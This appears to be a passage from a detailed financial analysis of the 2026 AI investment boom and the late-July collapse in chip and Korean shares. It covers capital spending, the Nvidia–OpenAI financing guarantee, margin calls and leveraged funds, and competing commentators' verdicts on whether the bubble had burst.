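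By 5 January the correction had become the main prediction. In *The Great AI Correction of 2026*, Bordoloi (2026) expected absurd valuations to come down and companies that merely added "AI" to their name to fail. He called this a sign of maturity, not a crash. In his column of 4 May, when chip shares were soaring, he predicted no fall in shares and wrote that only the story people told about AI needed correcting. Two months later he thought a massive correction was likely.

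He had allowed for a correction from the start, even when he wrote "never". The correction he expected grew from "a certain amount" in October to "massive" in July, while his view of the build-out stayed the same. But he never gave a date or a percentage. The chip index's later fall fits a massive correction, though that doesn't help anyone who bought in June after reading that the boom was thriving.

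He came closest to a testable forecast when he wrote that investment could reach $900 billion in 2026. If he meant the same four companies, that figure was probably much too high, because their own plans stood at $720–740 billion in late October (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

### Railway shares fell while railway building grew

Bordoloi argues mainly that spending has proved the critics wrong by rising every year. But companies decide what to build before they know what it will earn, so years of rising investment can't show that it is profitable.

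In Britain in the 1840s, railway construction kept growing after railway shares began to fall. Shares peaked in the summer of 1845 and had lost 64% by the end of 1849. Construction peaked in 1847, when the railways employed about twice as many construction workers as the British Army had soldiers, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* notes that railway investment peaked at 7% of GDP, several years after the rush of planning applications. For about two years, an optimist could have cited record construction as proof that the bubble had not burst, while shareholders were losing money. Railway companies needed years to build the lines that Parliament had approved. Data centres also take years to build, so hyperscalers' spending may reflect decisions made well before a fall in shares.

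Railway traffic grew between 1845 and 1850, and total revenue rose by more than half. But the companies added track much faster than customers, expanding the network from 2,536 miles to 6,621, so annual revenue per mile fell by 40%, from £3,470 to £2,080. Many investors lost heavily even though the industry was useful, growing and backed by physical assets.

Shares also collapsed after an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, but investors kept paying for construction, prices recovered, and those who held on earned more than the market. Continued building after a crash can therefore end well or badly for investors, depending on how much revenue the new capacity eventually brings in.

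Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, had doubts about this. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote on 22 June, the day of the chip index's record close, that Krishna considered the multi-trillion-dollar build-out a bubble. Vembu shared the concern. Rediff's *Zoho Founder Sridhar Vembu Questions AI Data Centre Spending Spree* (2026) reported that Zoho would pay for work on training data and on software that checks AI output, but would not join the build-out. Neither man runs one of the four big spenders, so they may know less about demand than the companies with the waiting lists, but they also have less reason to defend the spending.

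A rough calculation shows why returns worry them. With Landoni and Wang's ten-year asset life and 25% margin, an investment of $5.3 trillion would need about $2.1 trillion of AI revenue a year just to cover depreciation. The required revenue is lower to the extent that some of the spending is unrelated to AI, and higher if chips wear out sooner. In May Bordoloi put Microsoft's AI revenue at $37 billion a year, growing by 123%. Nobody could know in July 2026 whether growth would stay closer to that pace, which would take Microsoft alone to $915 billion after four more years, or to 30%, which would take it to only about $106 billion.

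### Buyers with profits of their own

Bordoloi's claim about who is paying for the boom is better supported. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, likewise argues that earlier technology booms ran mostly on venture capital, whereas large, profitable companies are paying for this one directly. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, drew a similar contrast with the dot-com companies. Today's "actually have business models and profits", he said, as quoted in the Oman Observer's *AI boom vs dot-com boom*. Alphabet, for example, earned $62.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $35.7 billion on capital projects.

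This matters if revenue disappoints. A company that has borrowed heavily may default, which hurts its lenders and can force it to sell assets at low prices. If Alphabet builds too many data centres, it earns a poor return and its shares probably fall, but it can rent out the spare capacity and carry on. The hyperscalers could therefore make a very expensive mistake without causing a chain of bankruptcies like the one that followed the telecoms boom.

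Their profits don't cover all their spending, however. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was 13% lower in the first quarter than a year before, and Amazon's was barely above zero. Bordoloi himself cited a Forbes report that the total might shrink to almost nothing. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reported an analyst's September estimate that the four would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate. On that estimate, a third of the money would have to come from cash reserves, lenders or new investors.

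The hyperscalers' profits also protect them better than they protect the chipmakers. A company that pays for data centres out of its own cash can order fewer next year and remain healthy. Nvidia or Micron loses the same sale whether a rich customer chooses not to order or a customer goes bankrupt.

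## 27 to 29 July: the collapse in Korean and memory-chip shares

Three weeks after Bordoloi's column, the fall in chip shares became a collapse in Seoul and Tokyo. Samsung and SK Hynix made up more than half of the KOSPI, the main South Korean share index, so a slump in memory-chip shares dragged down the whole Korean market. This had already happened on 13 July, when the KOSPI lost 8.95% and SK Hynix 15.37%, according to Lee Yeon-woo (2026), in *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off*. Two weeks later the index was at roughly the same level.

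### Three sessions in Seoul

Korean chip shares rose on Monday 27 July. Samsung gained 1.8% and SK Hynix 3.4%, while the KOSPI rose 0.97% (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *KOSPI ends slightly higher after intraday swings*). The losses began that night in New York, where Nvidia fell nearly 5%, Sandisk 11% and the chip index 2.2%. SK Hynix's US-listed shares closed at $143.02, below the $149 investors had paid earlier in the month.

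On Tuesday the KOSPI opened 5.3% lower and kept falling. The exchange halted trading for 20 minutes at about 10:14 a.m. It was the seventh such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The index closed down 10.8%. Samsung had its worst day in almost two decades, according to a Reuters report that Internetua summarised in *Інвестори масово тікають із ШІ* (2026). In Tokyo the memory maker Kioxia lost about 18%.

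American chip shares fell again a few hours later. Sandisk lost 14.2%, Micron 8.9%, AMD 8.2% and the chip index 4.5%. But *Wall Street's flip from AI to less-loved stocks accelerates* (2026) reported that the Dow rose 1% and the S&P 500 gained 0.2%. So the rotation out of chips that had begun early in the month continued.

The KOSPI was up 3.4% in early trading on Wednesday, but it reversed about an hour and a half after the opening. The exchange halted trading again at 12:32 p.m., and at its lowest point the index was down 12.6%. It closed 6% lower at 5,663.24, although SK Hynix had just announced record quarterly earnings.

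| | Tuesday 28 July | Wednesday 29 July | Both days together |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOSPI | −10.8% | −6.0% | −16.2% |
| Samsung Electronics | −13.4% | −5.2% | −17.9% |
| SK Hynix | −14.7% | −9.6% | −22.9% |
| Kioxia | −18.3% | −13.9% | −29.6% |
| TSMC | −3% | −3.5% | −6% |
| CXMT (China) | −4% | +12.7% | +8% |

Some accounts put these falls on the wrong day, probably because Tuesday's session in Seoul began at 8 p.m. on Monday in New York. The World Socialist Web Site's *Major global selloff in chip stocks* (2026) dates the Korean losses of 14.7% and 13.4% to Monday, when both shares rose. *"아침·저녁 폭락" 전세계 반도체株 '아우성'* (김, 2026), the source for Wednesday's moves in Kioxia and CXMT, misprints SK Hynix's Tuesday loss of 14.65% as 24.65%.

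### Fears of a memory glut

CXMT, the only company in the table that gained, is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers. It raised at least $8.6 billion by selling shares in Shanghai, and the shares closed 466% above the issue price on Monday, their first day of trading, according to *Wall Street mixed early as chip sell-off continues* (2026), an Associated Press report published by BNN Bloomberg.

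Investors feared that CXMT would use the money to make more memory and end the shortage. If buyers want 105 million chips and factories can make only 100 million, buyers outbid one another and the price soars. If a new factory then adds 10 million chips, sellers have to compete instead, and the price can drop sharply, and profits by even more, even though demand hasn't changed.

A glut did not look imminent, however. SK Hynix alone planned capital spending of at least $31 billion, more than three times what CXMT had raised. The 466% jump brought CXMT no extra cash because it had already sold the shares at the lower price. A high share price does make it cheaper to raise more later, though. *중국발 반도체 쇼크에 무너진 증시* (이, 2026) reported that Korean analysts expected little immediate damage to memory prices or earnings because supply was short and CXMT's technology lagged. The Korean companies' lead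 was clearest in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory used alongside AI processors.

News about chipmaking equipment made the longer-term threat look more serious. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026), a Reuters report, described Chinese progress on deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. US restrictions on imported equipment slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers, but they would matter less if those companies could buy good machines at home. Western equipment makers would also lose sales. ASML's shares fell 2.9% on Tuesday. But China was still developing these tools, and chipmakers need many reliable machines before they can expand.

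Apple was a possible buyer for the extra Chinese chips. It had reportedly lobbied the Trump administration for permission to use Chinese-made chips in some products. If it succeeded, Chinese suppliers could win orders that might otherwise go to Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron.

SK Hynix added to the supply worries on Wednesday. Its quarterly profit had risen sixfold, but it was raising its capital spending and gave few details about returning money to shareholders. It had also signed supply contracts with more than ten customers, normally for five years, but left investors unsure how prices would be set. A contract that fixes only the quantity does little to protect profits when prices fall. Lee Kyung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, thought the vague answers had prolonged worries about the memory market.

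Cheaper Chinese AI models threatened demand for chips. If a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs half as much computing power for each task, the same work requires half as many chips. Chip sales then hold up only if customers run twice as many tasks, which could happen, since people usually use more of something when it gets cheaper. The threat was already public before 27 July. Moonshot had unveiled K3 on 17 July, and the KOSPI had fallen 4.46% on the following Monday, according to Lee Yeon-woo (2026), in *KOSPI falls toward 6,500 as chip sentiment remains weak*.

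### Nvidia offers to guarantee its customer's debts

On Sunday 26 July the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of financing for OpenAI's use of a 10-gigawatt data-centre site in southern Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, was developing the site. *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, put the cost of the whole project at more than $500 billion including chips, though some reports mistakenly gave it as $250 billion. The guarantee would cover the lease and debt, and Nvidia was separately discussing up to $350 billion of finance for OpenAI's chip purchases.

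OpenAI needed a guarantor because it had no investment-grade credit rating, which indicates that a borrower is unlikely to default. A guarantee would let lenders collect from Nvidia if OpenAI failed to pay, so they could lend more or charge less interest. Nvidia would get years of orders in return.

A supplier that guarantees a customer's loan risks losing its profit on the sale. Suppose a chipmaker sells a customer $100 million of chips that cost $30 million to make. The chips will go into a building that costs another $100 million, which the customer can borrow only if the chipmaker guarantees the loan. The chipmaker reports a $70 million profit, and keeps all of it if the customer repays the loan. If the customer fails and the lender recovers only $20 million from the building, the chipmaker must pay the remaining $80 million and loses $10 million overall.

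A loss of this kind would probably also come when Nvidia's other customers were cutting their orders, because OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI disappoints. SK Hynix is exposed to the same risk because it supplies Nvidia with HBM.

The guarantee made investors doubt how much computing power OpenAI could afford on its own credit. Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, described the arrangement as "around and around we go", according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). Burry was betting against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if other investors agreed with him.

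A $250 billion guarantee would have equalled about three-quarters of Nvidia's annual revenue at its recent rate of sales. Lucent's lending commitments in the telecoms boom were about a fifth of its annual revenue. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Nvidia would have taken on the risk gradually as construction went ahead, and would have paid nothing unless OpenAI defaulted.

The talks ended in a smaller deal in August. *NVIDIA инвестирует в SB Energy $1,5 млрд и обеспечит ИИ-инфраструктуру для OpenAI* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a 20-year lease and that SB Energy will build, own and run the site. Nvidia invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy and agreed to back only the first phase. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) puts that phase at 4.25 gigawatts. *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease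 Backed By Nvidia* (Kanchwala) puts it at 5 gigawatts and adds that Nvidia will be the exclusive chip supplier.

Nvidia cut the guarantee from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The guarantee now covered only about half of the site, so the amount per gigawatt may have changed little. The cut more than halved Nvidia's maximum loss, but the company was still guaranteeing financing for one of its biggest customers.

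### Why the fall was so much larger in Seoul

Two of these triggers don't easily explain why Korean shares collapsed on Tuesday. CXMT began trading on Monday, and Reuters had relayed the report about Nvidia by Monday morning in Asia, yet Samsung and SK Hynix rose that day. The main change overnight was the fall in American chip shares, but the chip index lost only 2.2%, and the KOSPI then lost 10.8%.

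Oil prices don't explain the difference either. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) partly blamed tensions in the Middle East and surging oil prices, but the Associated Press reported that oil fell by more than 2% on Tuesday.

Borrowed money is a better explanation. Small investors had helped to drive the Korean rally with loans and leveraged funds, according to *South Korean stocks tumble a second day, sparking trading suspension* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Loans and leveraged funds can both force sales after prices fall, whatever investors think the shares are worth.

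### Margin calls

An investor who buys shares with a margin loan borrows from a broker and pledges the shares as security. The broker wants those shares to stay worth comfortably more than the loan.

Suppose an investor buys 100 million won of Samsung shares at Monday's close, using 40 million of savings and a loan of 60 million. The broker requires the shares to be worth at least 140% of the loan, or 84 million won. After Tuesday's fall of 13.4% they are worth 86.6 million, which is just enough. After Wednesday's fall of 5.2% they are worth 82.1 million, so the broker demands more cash (a margin call).

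If the investor can't pay, the broker sells some of the shares to reduce the loan. The shortfall is 1.9 million won, but the broker has to sell about 4.8 million won of shares to eliminate it, because each sale reduces the value of the investor's holding as well as the loan. The investor has already lost 45% of the original savings on a share that fell 18%. If many brokers sell at once, the price drops further and other investors get margin calls.

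### Funds that must sell after a fall

Leveraged funds are designed to return a multiple of a share's daily move. In South Korea, investors could buy exchange-traded funds of this kind that tracked only Samsung or only SK Hynix. Investors in these funds don't receive margin calls, but each fund has to adjust its holdings every day to maintain that multiple.

Suppose a fund promises twice the daily move of SK Hynix, and its investors have 100 billion won in it. The fund needs a position of 200 billion won in the shares, either directly or through contracts with banks. The table shows what happens to the fund over the two days, in billions of won, assuming nobody adds or withdraws money.

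| At the close on | Investors' money | Position before selling | Position needed | Amount to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Tuesday (SK Hynix −14.65%) | 70.7 | 170.7 | 141.4 | 29.3 |
| Wednesday (SK Hynix −9.61%) | 57.1 | 127.8 | 114.2 | 13.6 |

On Tuesday the position loses 29.3 billion won, all of which comes out of the investors' 100 billion. The fund now has 70.7 billion of their money and a position of 170.7 billion, about 2.4 times as much. To get back to twice as much, it must sell 29.3 billion won of SK Hynix, or 17% of its position, after the price has fallen.

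In general, a fund that promises L times the daily move, with A of investors' money, must sell

L × (L − 1) × A × the day's fall.

A fund that promises twice the move must sell 2 × 100 × 0.1465 = 29.3. One that promises three times the move would have to sell three times as much. If the fund uses contracts, the banks on the other side usually sell the shares instead. By the same formula, these funds must buy after a rise, so they probably helped push prices up earlier in the year.

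Korean regulators were already trying to limit the funds. From Friday 31 July, investors would need a cash deposit of at least 30 million won, about $20,000, to buy them. Lee Eog-weon, chairman of the Financial Services Commission, also suggested capping them at 20% of a person's financial investments, according to *'Black Tuesday'* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026).

### What trading halts can do

The Korean exchange can halt trading in two ways. A "sidecar" stops computerised program trading for five minutes after a sharp move in futures prices. A circuit breaker stops all trading for 20 minutes if the index stays more than 8% down for over a minute, and a ten-minute auction then sets a new price. A 15% fall triggers a second halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 6 pct, trigger consecutive trading halts* (2026).

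A halt gives borrowers time to find cash and buyers time to consider whether shares have become cheap. But it doesn't reduce anyone's loan or the amount a leveraged fund must sell. Investors may also rush to sell before a halt if they fear being unable to sell during it. The KOSPI fell further after the circuit breaker on both days.

### How much of the selling was forced?

The exchange's daily figures show only which groups bought and sold, not how much of the selling was forced. They suggest that individual investors acted very differently on the two days.

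| Net purchases, trillion won | Tuesday 28 July | Wednesday 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | −4.98 | −0.76 |
| Individual investors | +4.32 | −2.93 |
| Institutions | +0.64 | +3.61 |

On Tuesday foreigners did most of the net selling, and individuals bought nearly as much as foreigners sold. Margin calls therefore can't have been the main source of that day's selling, although some individuals may have had to sell while others bought. On Wednesday individuals became the largest net sellers, which is consistent with either margin calls or ordinary panic. Institutions, which include fund managers, were net buyers on both days, so other institutions must have bought more than any leveraged funds sold.

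Wednesday's price swings are stronger evidence that something other than chip profits was moving the market. The KOSPI rebounded nearly 8% from its low to the close in less than three hours. Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, said that falls like this usually came with a financial crisis, a war or a bursting bubble, but that there were "few clear signs" of such a crisis (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026, *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off*).

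Forced selling can explain why Korean shares fell so fast, but it doesn't show whether their June prices were justified. If the forced sales left the shares cheap, they should have recovered once the selling stopped. The Japanese bank Nomura expected a recovery and kept its KOSPI target at 10,000 to 11,000, at least 77% above Wednesday's close.

### Down by a third, but still far above January

By Wednesday's close, the KOSPI had lost more than 31.8% in July, a bigger fall than in any month of the 1997 Asian financial crisis. It was 39.7% below its intraday peak on 19 June. By Tuesday's close, Samsung and SK Hynix had each lost more than a third of their value in July, but SK Hynix was still up 138% for the year and Samsung 83%. Wednesday's losses reduced those gains to about 115% and 73%.

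After Wednesday's fall, $100 put into SK Hynix at the start of the year was worth about $215, while $100 put in at the end of June was worth less than $61.

Other memory shares had fallen further. By Tuesday Kioxia, which had briefly been Japan's most valuable company, had lost half its value in a month. Sandisk had lost more than half its value in July but was still worth about four times as much as in January. Both falls exceeded the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues use to define a crash, though they apply that threshold to whole industries. The chip index had fallen much less, so whether commentators that week declared the bubble over or called such talk premature could depend on which shares they looked at.

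## 29 and 30 July: "It's done" against "premature"

On Wednesday 29 July, the day of the KOSPI's second plunge, 3DNews reported that talk of an AI crash was premature. The chip index fell more than 5% in New York that day. Five and a half hours after the close, MacroBusiness published Llewellyn-Smith's verdict that the AI bubble was done. On Thursday the chip index rose 8.19%.

3DNews mostly relayed a Bloomberg column, and MacroBusiness mostly reprinted market commentary from a source it calls TME. The headlines contradict each other, but the two analyses similarly describe investors selling chip shares after crowding into them.

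### The level of the chip index at the end of July

| Close on | Chip index | Below the record | Gain since the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | about 11,050 | 24.5% | 56% |
| 29 July | about 10,500 | 28% | 48% |
| 30 July | about 11,360 | 22% | 60% |
| 31 July | about 11,330 | 23% | 60% |

These levels are estimates. The first comes from Dow Jones' *Nasdaq-100 Is on the Edge of Correction Territory*, which put the index 24.5% below its record. The next two come from applying the daily moves reported in Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS's *晶片股拋售潮未止 美股收黑費半跌逾5%* (2026) and Chinese securities newspaper 中国证券報's *美股存储巨头，全线大涨，微软市值猛增3万亿元* (2026). The last comes from applying July's 20.6% loss to the end-of-June level. 每日经济新闻 recorded 11,612.38 during Friday's session, when the index was up 2%, which implies a Thursday close of about 11,385, very close to the estimate.

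July was the chip index's worst month since October 2008, according to *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026), a Bloomberg report in Fortune. As of Friday afternoon, the S&P 500 was on course to lose only 0.2% for the month, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026).

By Friday's close, the index had gained 8% from Wednesday's close, the last before Llewellyn-Smith's article appeared, but only 2.5% from Tuesday's, the last before 3DNews published. To set a new record, it needed to rise 29% from Friday's level, compared with 39% from Wednesday's.

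### Two headlines from MacroBusiness

Llewellyn-Smith had already announced the end of the bubble that month, in MacroBusiness' *AI bubble pops* (2026), dated 17 July. Only the openings of that article and the "done" article are outside the paywall. Both openings credit their charts to "TME". This is almost certainly The Market Ear, a market-commentary service, because Llewellyn-Smith introduced the same kind of text in MacroBusiness' *AI is going to crash* (2026) with the words "The Market Ear is sanguine".

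The opening of the 17 July article is far milder than its headline and describes a correction rather than a burst bubble. Under the subheading "Technical correction", TME reported that chip shares had fallen 16% from their June record and were close to a bear market. It said that prices had become very volatile and too many investors still held the same shares, but that several indicators suggested "the cycle may have further to run". The 16% figure was out of date when the article appeared. MacroBusiness last edited the text about an hour before the New York close on 16 July, and by the close the chip index was 18.9% below its record.

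The opening of the 30 July article is gloomier. TME described a "violent reset" of one of the world's most crowded trades, six weeks after the peak of the Korean frenzy. Shares had become cheaper relative to profits, investors had reduced their borrowing and the momentum trade had collapsed. TME asked "whether enough excess has now been flushed from the system". Llewellyn-Smith put "It's done" above this question about whether the selling might be nearly over, though an investor could read the question as a reason to start buying.

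The timing was also unlucky. He last edited this article at about 2:30 p.m. New York time on Wednesday, before the market closed and before Microsoft and Meta published the results that set off Thursday's rebound. The results were out by the time it went online.

An earlier July article, MacroBusiness' *Chugging into full AI bust* (2026), is free to read in full and shows how Llewellyn-Smith puts these pieces together. TME supplies almost all the text and charts, and he adds a few lines at the top and bottom. There, too, TME left the outcome open, asking whether the weakness in memory shares was "a healthy reset or the beginning of a broader unwind". Llewellyn-Smith was more pessimistic, though he added that investors should expect "another leg up" in AI shares if the dollar changed direction. One of his reasons was that Meta was giving up on capital spending, but on 29 July Meta raised its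 spending plan for the year.

Llewellyn-Smith is the founder and editor of MacroBusiness and chief strategist of two investment products, MB Fund and MB Super. If he had moved clients' money out of chip shares, he would have a reason to want them to fall, but his biography includes nothing about what the funds held. MacroBusiness also sells subscriptions, so it gains from alarming headlines. These interests are a stronger reason to doubt the verdict "It's done" than to doubt TME's figures, which anyone can check against market prices.

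### A bubble in the chips but not in their buyers

Llewellyn-Smith's claim that the bubble had always been in chips, not in the hyperscalers buying them, is much narrower than his headline. If he is right, chip shares can collapse while Microsoft's shares hold up and data-centre building continues. The claim also differs from his view two days earlier in MacroBusiness' *Bursting bubble says no to TACO* (2026), whose title refers to the traders' joke that "Trump always chickens out". There he thought the core companies were fine and the danger lay with heavily indebted companies at the fringes of AI. Samsung and Micron are large, profitable suppliers, so a bubble in their shares is a different problem from bad debts at the fringes.

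Share prices in July gave the narrower claim some support. Fortune (2026) reported on 28 July that, by the calculations of Ohsung Kwon of the bank Wells Fargo, the correlation between chip shares and hyperscalers' shares had fallen to −31%, the lowest ever. A correlation of 100% means two groups of shares move in step, and −100% means they move in opposite directions, so chip shares now tended slightly to rise when hyperscalers' shares fell. Many investors had been buying chip shares and selling hyperscalers' shares, on the theory that chipmakers were taking the profits from AI while hyperscalers bore the costs.

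Meta had just raised its spending plan, which meant higher costs for Meta and more income for its suppliers. On Thursday 30 July, Meta's shares fell nearly 8% while the chip index rose more than 8%. Microsoft was also expanding its data centres, but its shares gained more than 15%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks advance as tech shares rebound* (2026). Its Azure cloud business had passed $100 billion of annual revenue for the first time. Investors seemed happy for a hyperscaler to spend heavily as long as they could see the revenue.

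Kwon expected the split between the two groups to end soon. Investors were starting to ask whether the hyperscalers would earn enough on their data centres, and whether they would cut spending if they didn't. The reason for any cuts would determine whether Llewellyn-Smith's distinction survives. If Microsoft finds that more efficient models let it serve the same customers with half as many new chips, Nvidia loses sales, but Microsoft saves money and its shares may well rise. If Microsoft instead cuts because customers won't pay for AI, Nvidia loses the same sales and Microsoft is left with data centres that earn too little, which would mean the bubble had been in both groups.

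The index company MSCI later published figures for the five weeks to 28 July in *Markets in Focus* (2026). Hardware companies had increased their sales by about 35% and their own capital spending by only 13%. Cloud computing was the only part of the AI business where spending had clearly grown faster than revenue. MSCI concluded that worries about spending did not explain the fall, since the companies whose shares fell most were not the ones overspending.

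That argument overlooks the fact that a hardware company's sales are largely a cloud company's capital spending, so rapid sales growth at Nvidia or Micron does little to show that their customers can keep paying. MSCI's data fit the idea that chip shares were the overpriced ones, while any excessive investment was by the hyperscalers. Llewellyn-Smith's sentence is reasonable as a claim about share prices, but much less convincing about who had taken the bigger gamble on AI.

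### Bloomberg's case that the fall was overdone

The column that 3DNews relayed was headlined "Dramatic reversal in the AI trade looks overdone". The same day, 金融界 carried a Chinese text, credited to the financial news service 智通财经, with the same argument and main figure. It is probably a translation of the column, although it doesn't credit Bloomberg.

In the Chinese text, "premature" describes the selling of the previous few days, which had accelerated because investors feared Chinese competition, rather than a crash in general. The main example is ASML, whose shares had fallen on news of Chinese lithography machines. The analyst Masahiro Wakasugi thought that Chinese rivals could eventually put 20% of ASML's sales and operating profit at risk, but might need another seven to ten years to close the technology gap. Profits a decade away still count towards a share's value today, so some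 fall made sense, but the threat gave investors little reason to sell in a hurry.

The rest of the argument is about how investors had placed their money. UBS offers baskets of shares that let clients bet on a theme in a single trade. One basket holds companies that benefit from AI spending, including chipmakers, and another holds companies that investors think AI could disrupt. In July the first basket trailed the second by a record 42 percentage points.

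A gap of 42 points could mean that the first basket fell 30% while the second rose 12%, or that the first fell 42% while the second stayed flat. MSCI's figures for similar groups give a rough idea of how far each moved. From 22 June to 28 July, global AI hardware shares fell about 20% and AI software shares rose about 11%, a gap of 31 points. Hardware shares had gained about 106% between January and 22 June, so they were still up roughly 65% after the fall.

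Bloomberg's other evidence was the momentum trade, which had lost nearly all its gains since February according to 3DNews, and all of them according to the Chinese text. Traders usually measure momentum by comparing recent winners with recent losers, so the trade loses money whenever the losers catch up, even if the winners remain expensive. Its losses therefore don't mean that chip shares were back at their February prices. At its lowest close that week, the chip index was still about 38% above its end-of-March level.

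Volatility was also still climbing towards the levels seen during the Covid-19 pandemic. Earlier in the year it had risen with share prices, which is unusual because markets tend to be calmer when rising. Now it was rising while prices fell.

### Why this looked like investors cutting their positions

Many hedge funds buy shares they like and sell short those they dislike, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Suppose a fund has bought $100 million of chip shares and sold short $100 million of software shares. If it decides to take less risk, it sells the chip shares and buys back the software shares. Those trades push chip shares down and software shares up, although the fund has learned nothing new about AI. When many funds do this together, they can produce a gap like the one between the UBS baskets.

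High volatility pushes funds to sell. A fund's rules might allow it to gain or lose about $1 million on a typical day. If chip shares move 2% a day, the fund can hold $50 million of them. If they start moving 4% a day, it can hold only $25 million and must sell the other half. It can buy again once the market calms, which is one reason traders expect a rebound after this kind of selling.

MSCI found signs of the same process. At the end of June, crowding in shares that tend to exaggerate the market's moves was 1.5 standard deviations above normal. This was unusual but not extreme, since crowding would exceed that level about 7% of the time if it followed a bell curve. Several hedge funds with large AI holdings reported heavy losses as they sold and reduced their borrowing. If investors had been worried about how companies would finance their capital spending, MSCI would have expected them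 to start avoiding companies where it was growing rapidly, but they didn't.

The UBS gap has another possible explanation. Its second basket holds the companies that AI was supposed to harm, so an investor who decided that AI would be less powerful or less profitable than expected would also sell chipmakers and buy those companies. The gap shows that investors reversed an earlier bet, but not whether they did so to limit their risk or because they had stopped believing in it.

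The strength of Thursday's rebound suggests that investors had probably been worried about AI spending plans and were not only reducing risk, though it is only a partial test. Prices could have recovered without any news about AI if investors had only been reducing risk, but they recovered just after two hyperscalers had reassured investors about spending. 李, in *微软Meta财报“修复”AI信仰*, a report for the Chinese finance site 华尔街见闻, attributed the rebound mainly to Microsoft, whose Azure revenue had grown 43%, and to Meta's larger spending plan. Sandisk rose almost 26% that day and Micron more than 18%.

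Both explanations are probably partly true. An investor with a small holding can ignore a worrying report about AI spending, but one with an oversized holding and a loan may have to sell. Doubts about spending would then help explain why the fall began, and crowding would explain its size.

Korean shares rebounded even more sharply. On Friday 31 July the market rose 13%, enough to trigger another trading halt, while SK Hynix gained more than 27% and Samsung more than 20%. The rebound fits the idea that forced selling had pushed prices too low, but buying by the leveraged funds probably also exaggerated the recovery.

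### Bullish banks with an escape route

The Bloomberg argument had support from Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. Brian Garrett, Goldman's head of equity execution, thought the collapse of the momentum trade was more than half over. His team considered it reasonable to buy more AI shares but warned that momentum shares were still exceptionally volatile.

Arjun Goyal, Vittoria Volta and other strategists at Bank of America described the fall as a rotation, because health-care and financial shares were doing well. Even within the Magnificent Seven, Apple had risen while Alphabet and Nvidia fell. The strategists still regarded rising technology shares as the main long-term trend, but they advised clients to "rent" a rebound rather than own it, using a call spread (a combination of options) on a fund of chip shares.

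Suppose the fund trades at $100. An investor pays $6 for the right to buy it at $100 next month, and collects $2 by selling someone else the right to buy it at $115. The trade costs $4, which is the most the investor can lose, even if the fund drops to $60. The most they can make is $11, if the fund reaches $115 or more. Someone sure the fall was overdone would have little need for this protection, since buying the fund would give them all the recovery.

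The column's own evidence also showed, awkwardly for optimists, that the market hadn't risen even though 85% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported so far had beaten forecasts. That was the highest share in the five years that Bloomberg Intelligence had tracked. Daniela Hathorn of the trading firm Capital.com said that growing sales were no longer enough and that investors now wanted proof that heavy spending was turning into lasting profit.

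### Other verdicts in July

Forecasts of a quick recovery began almost as soon as the bear market did. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune on 18 July that Tom Lee, co-founder of the research firm Fundstrat, expected AI shares to rebound. Three days later, a UBS trading team suggested that the fall in momentum shares might be nearing its end, according to *Diese KI-Aktien könnten für Anlegerinnen und Anleger jetzt interessant sein* (2026) in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz. Both were early, as the chip index lost another 10% between 17 and 29 July.

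The newsletter 10x What Matters did better at about the same time. It said that the leading Asian AI shares would rebound only if the hyperscalers gave strong guidance, and that even then it "may be premature to call the start of the next rally". Few other commentators gave a condition that readers could check within days, and Thursday's rebound met this one.

In Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026), John Roque, who studies price charts at 22V Research, called the fall a correction. He thought chip shares had gone "to extremes" and that investors were now selling as rashly as they had bought. This leaves open what a sensible price would be. The fund manager Neuberger Berman was similarly calm when the index was about 18% below its peak. Its *CIO Weekly Perspectives* attributed much of the fall to investors locking in profits after a 94% rise in three months, and added that some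 small investors had put their money into SpaceX's new shares instead.

BNP Paribas Asset Management, the French bank's fund arm, compared the prices of emerging-market technology companies with analysts' forecasts of their earnings in *View from the markets* (2026). Chip shares cost 15.8 times forecast profit at the June peak and 14.2 times by 24 July, against a long-run average of 13.6. Makers of technology hardware were cheaper than their average even at the peak. Given the growth it expected, the firm didn't consider chip prices "excessive" or irrational.

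This is a serious argument against calling the June prices absurd, but it relies on the forecasts. If an investor pays $142 for a share that analysts expect to earn $10, the price is 14.2 times profit. If a memory glut cuts the profit to $5, the same price is 28.4 times profit. Micron's shares had also looked cheap in June relative to forecast profit.

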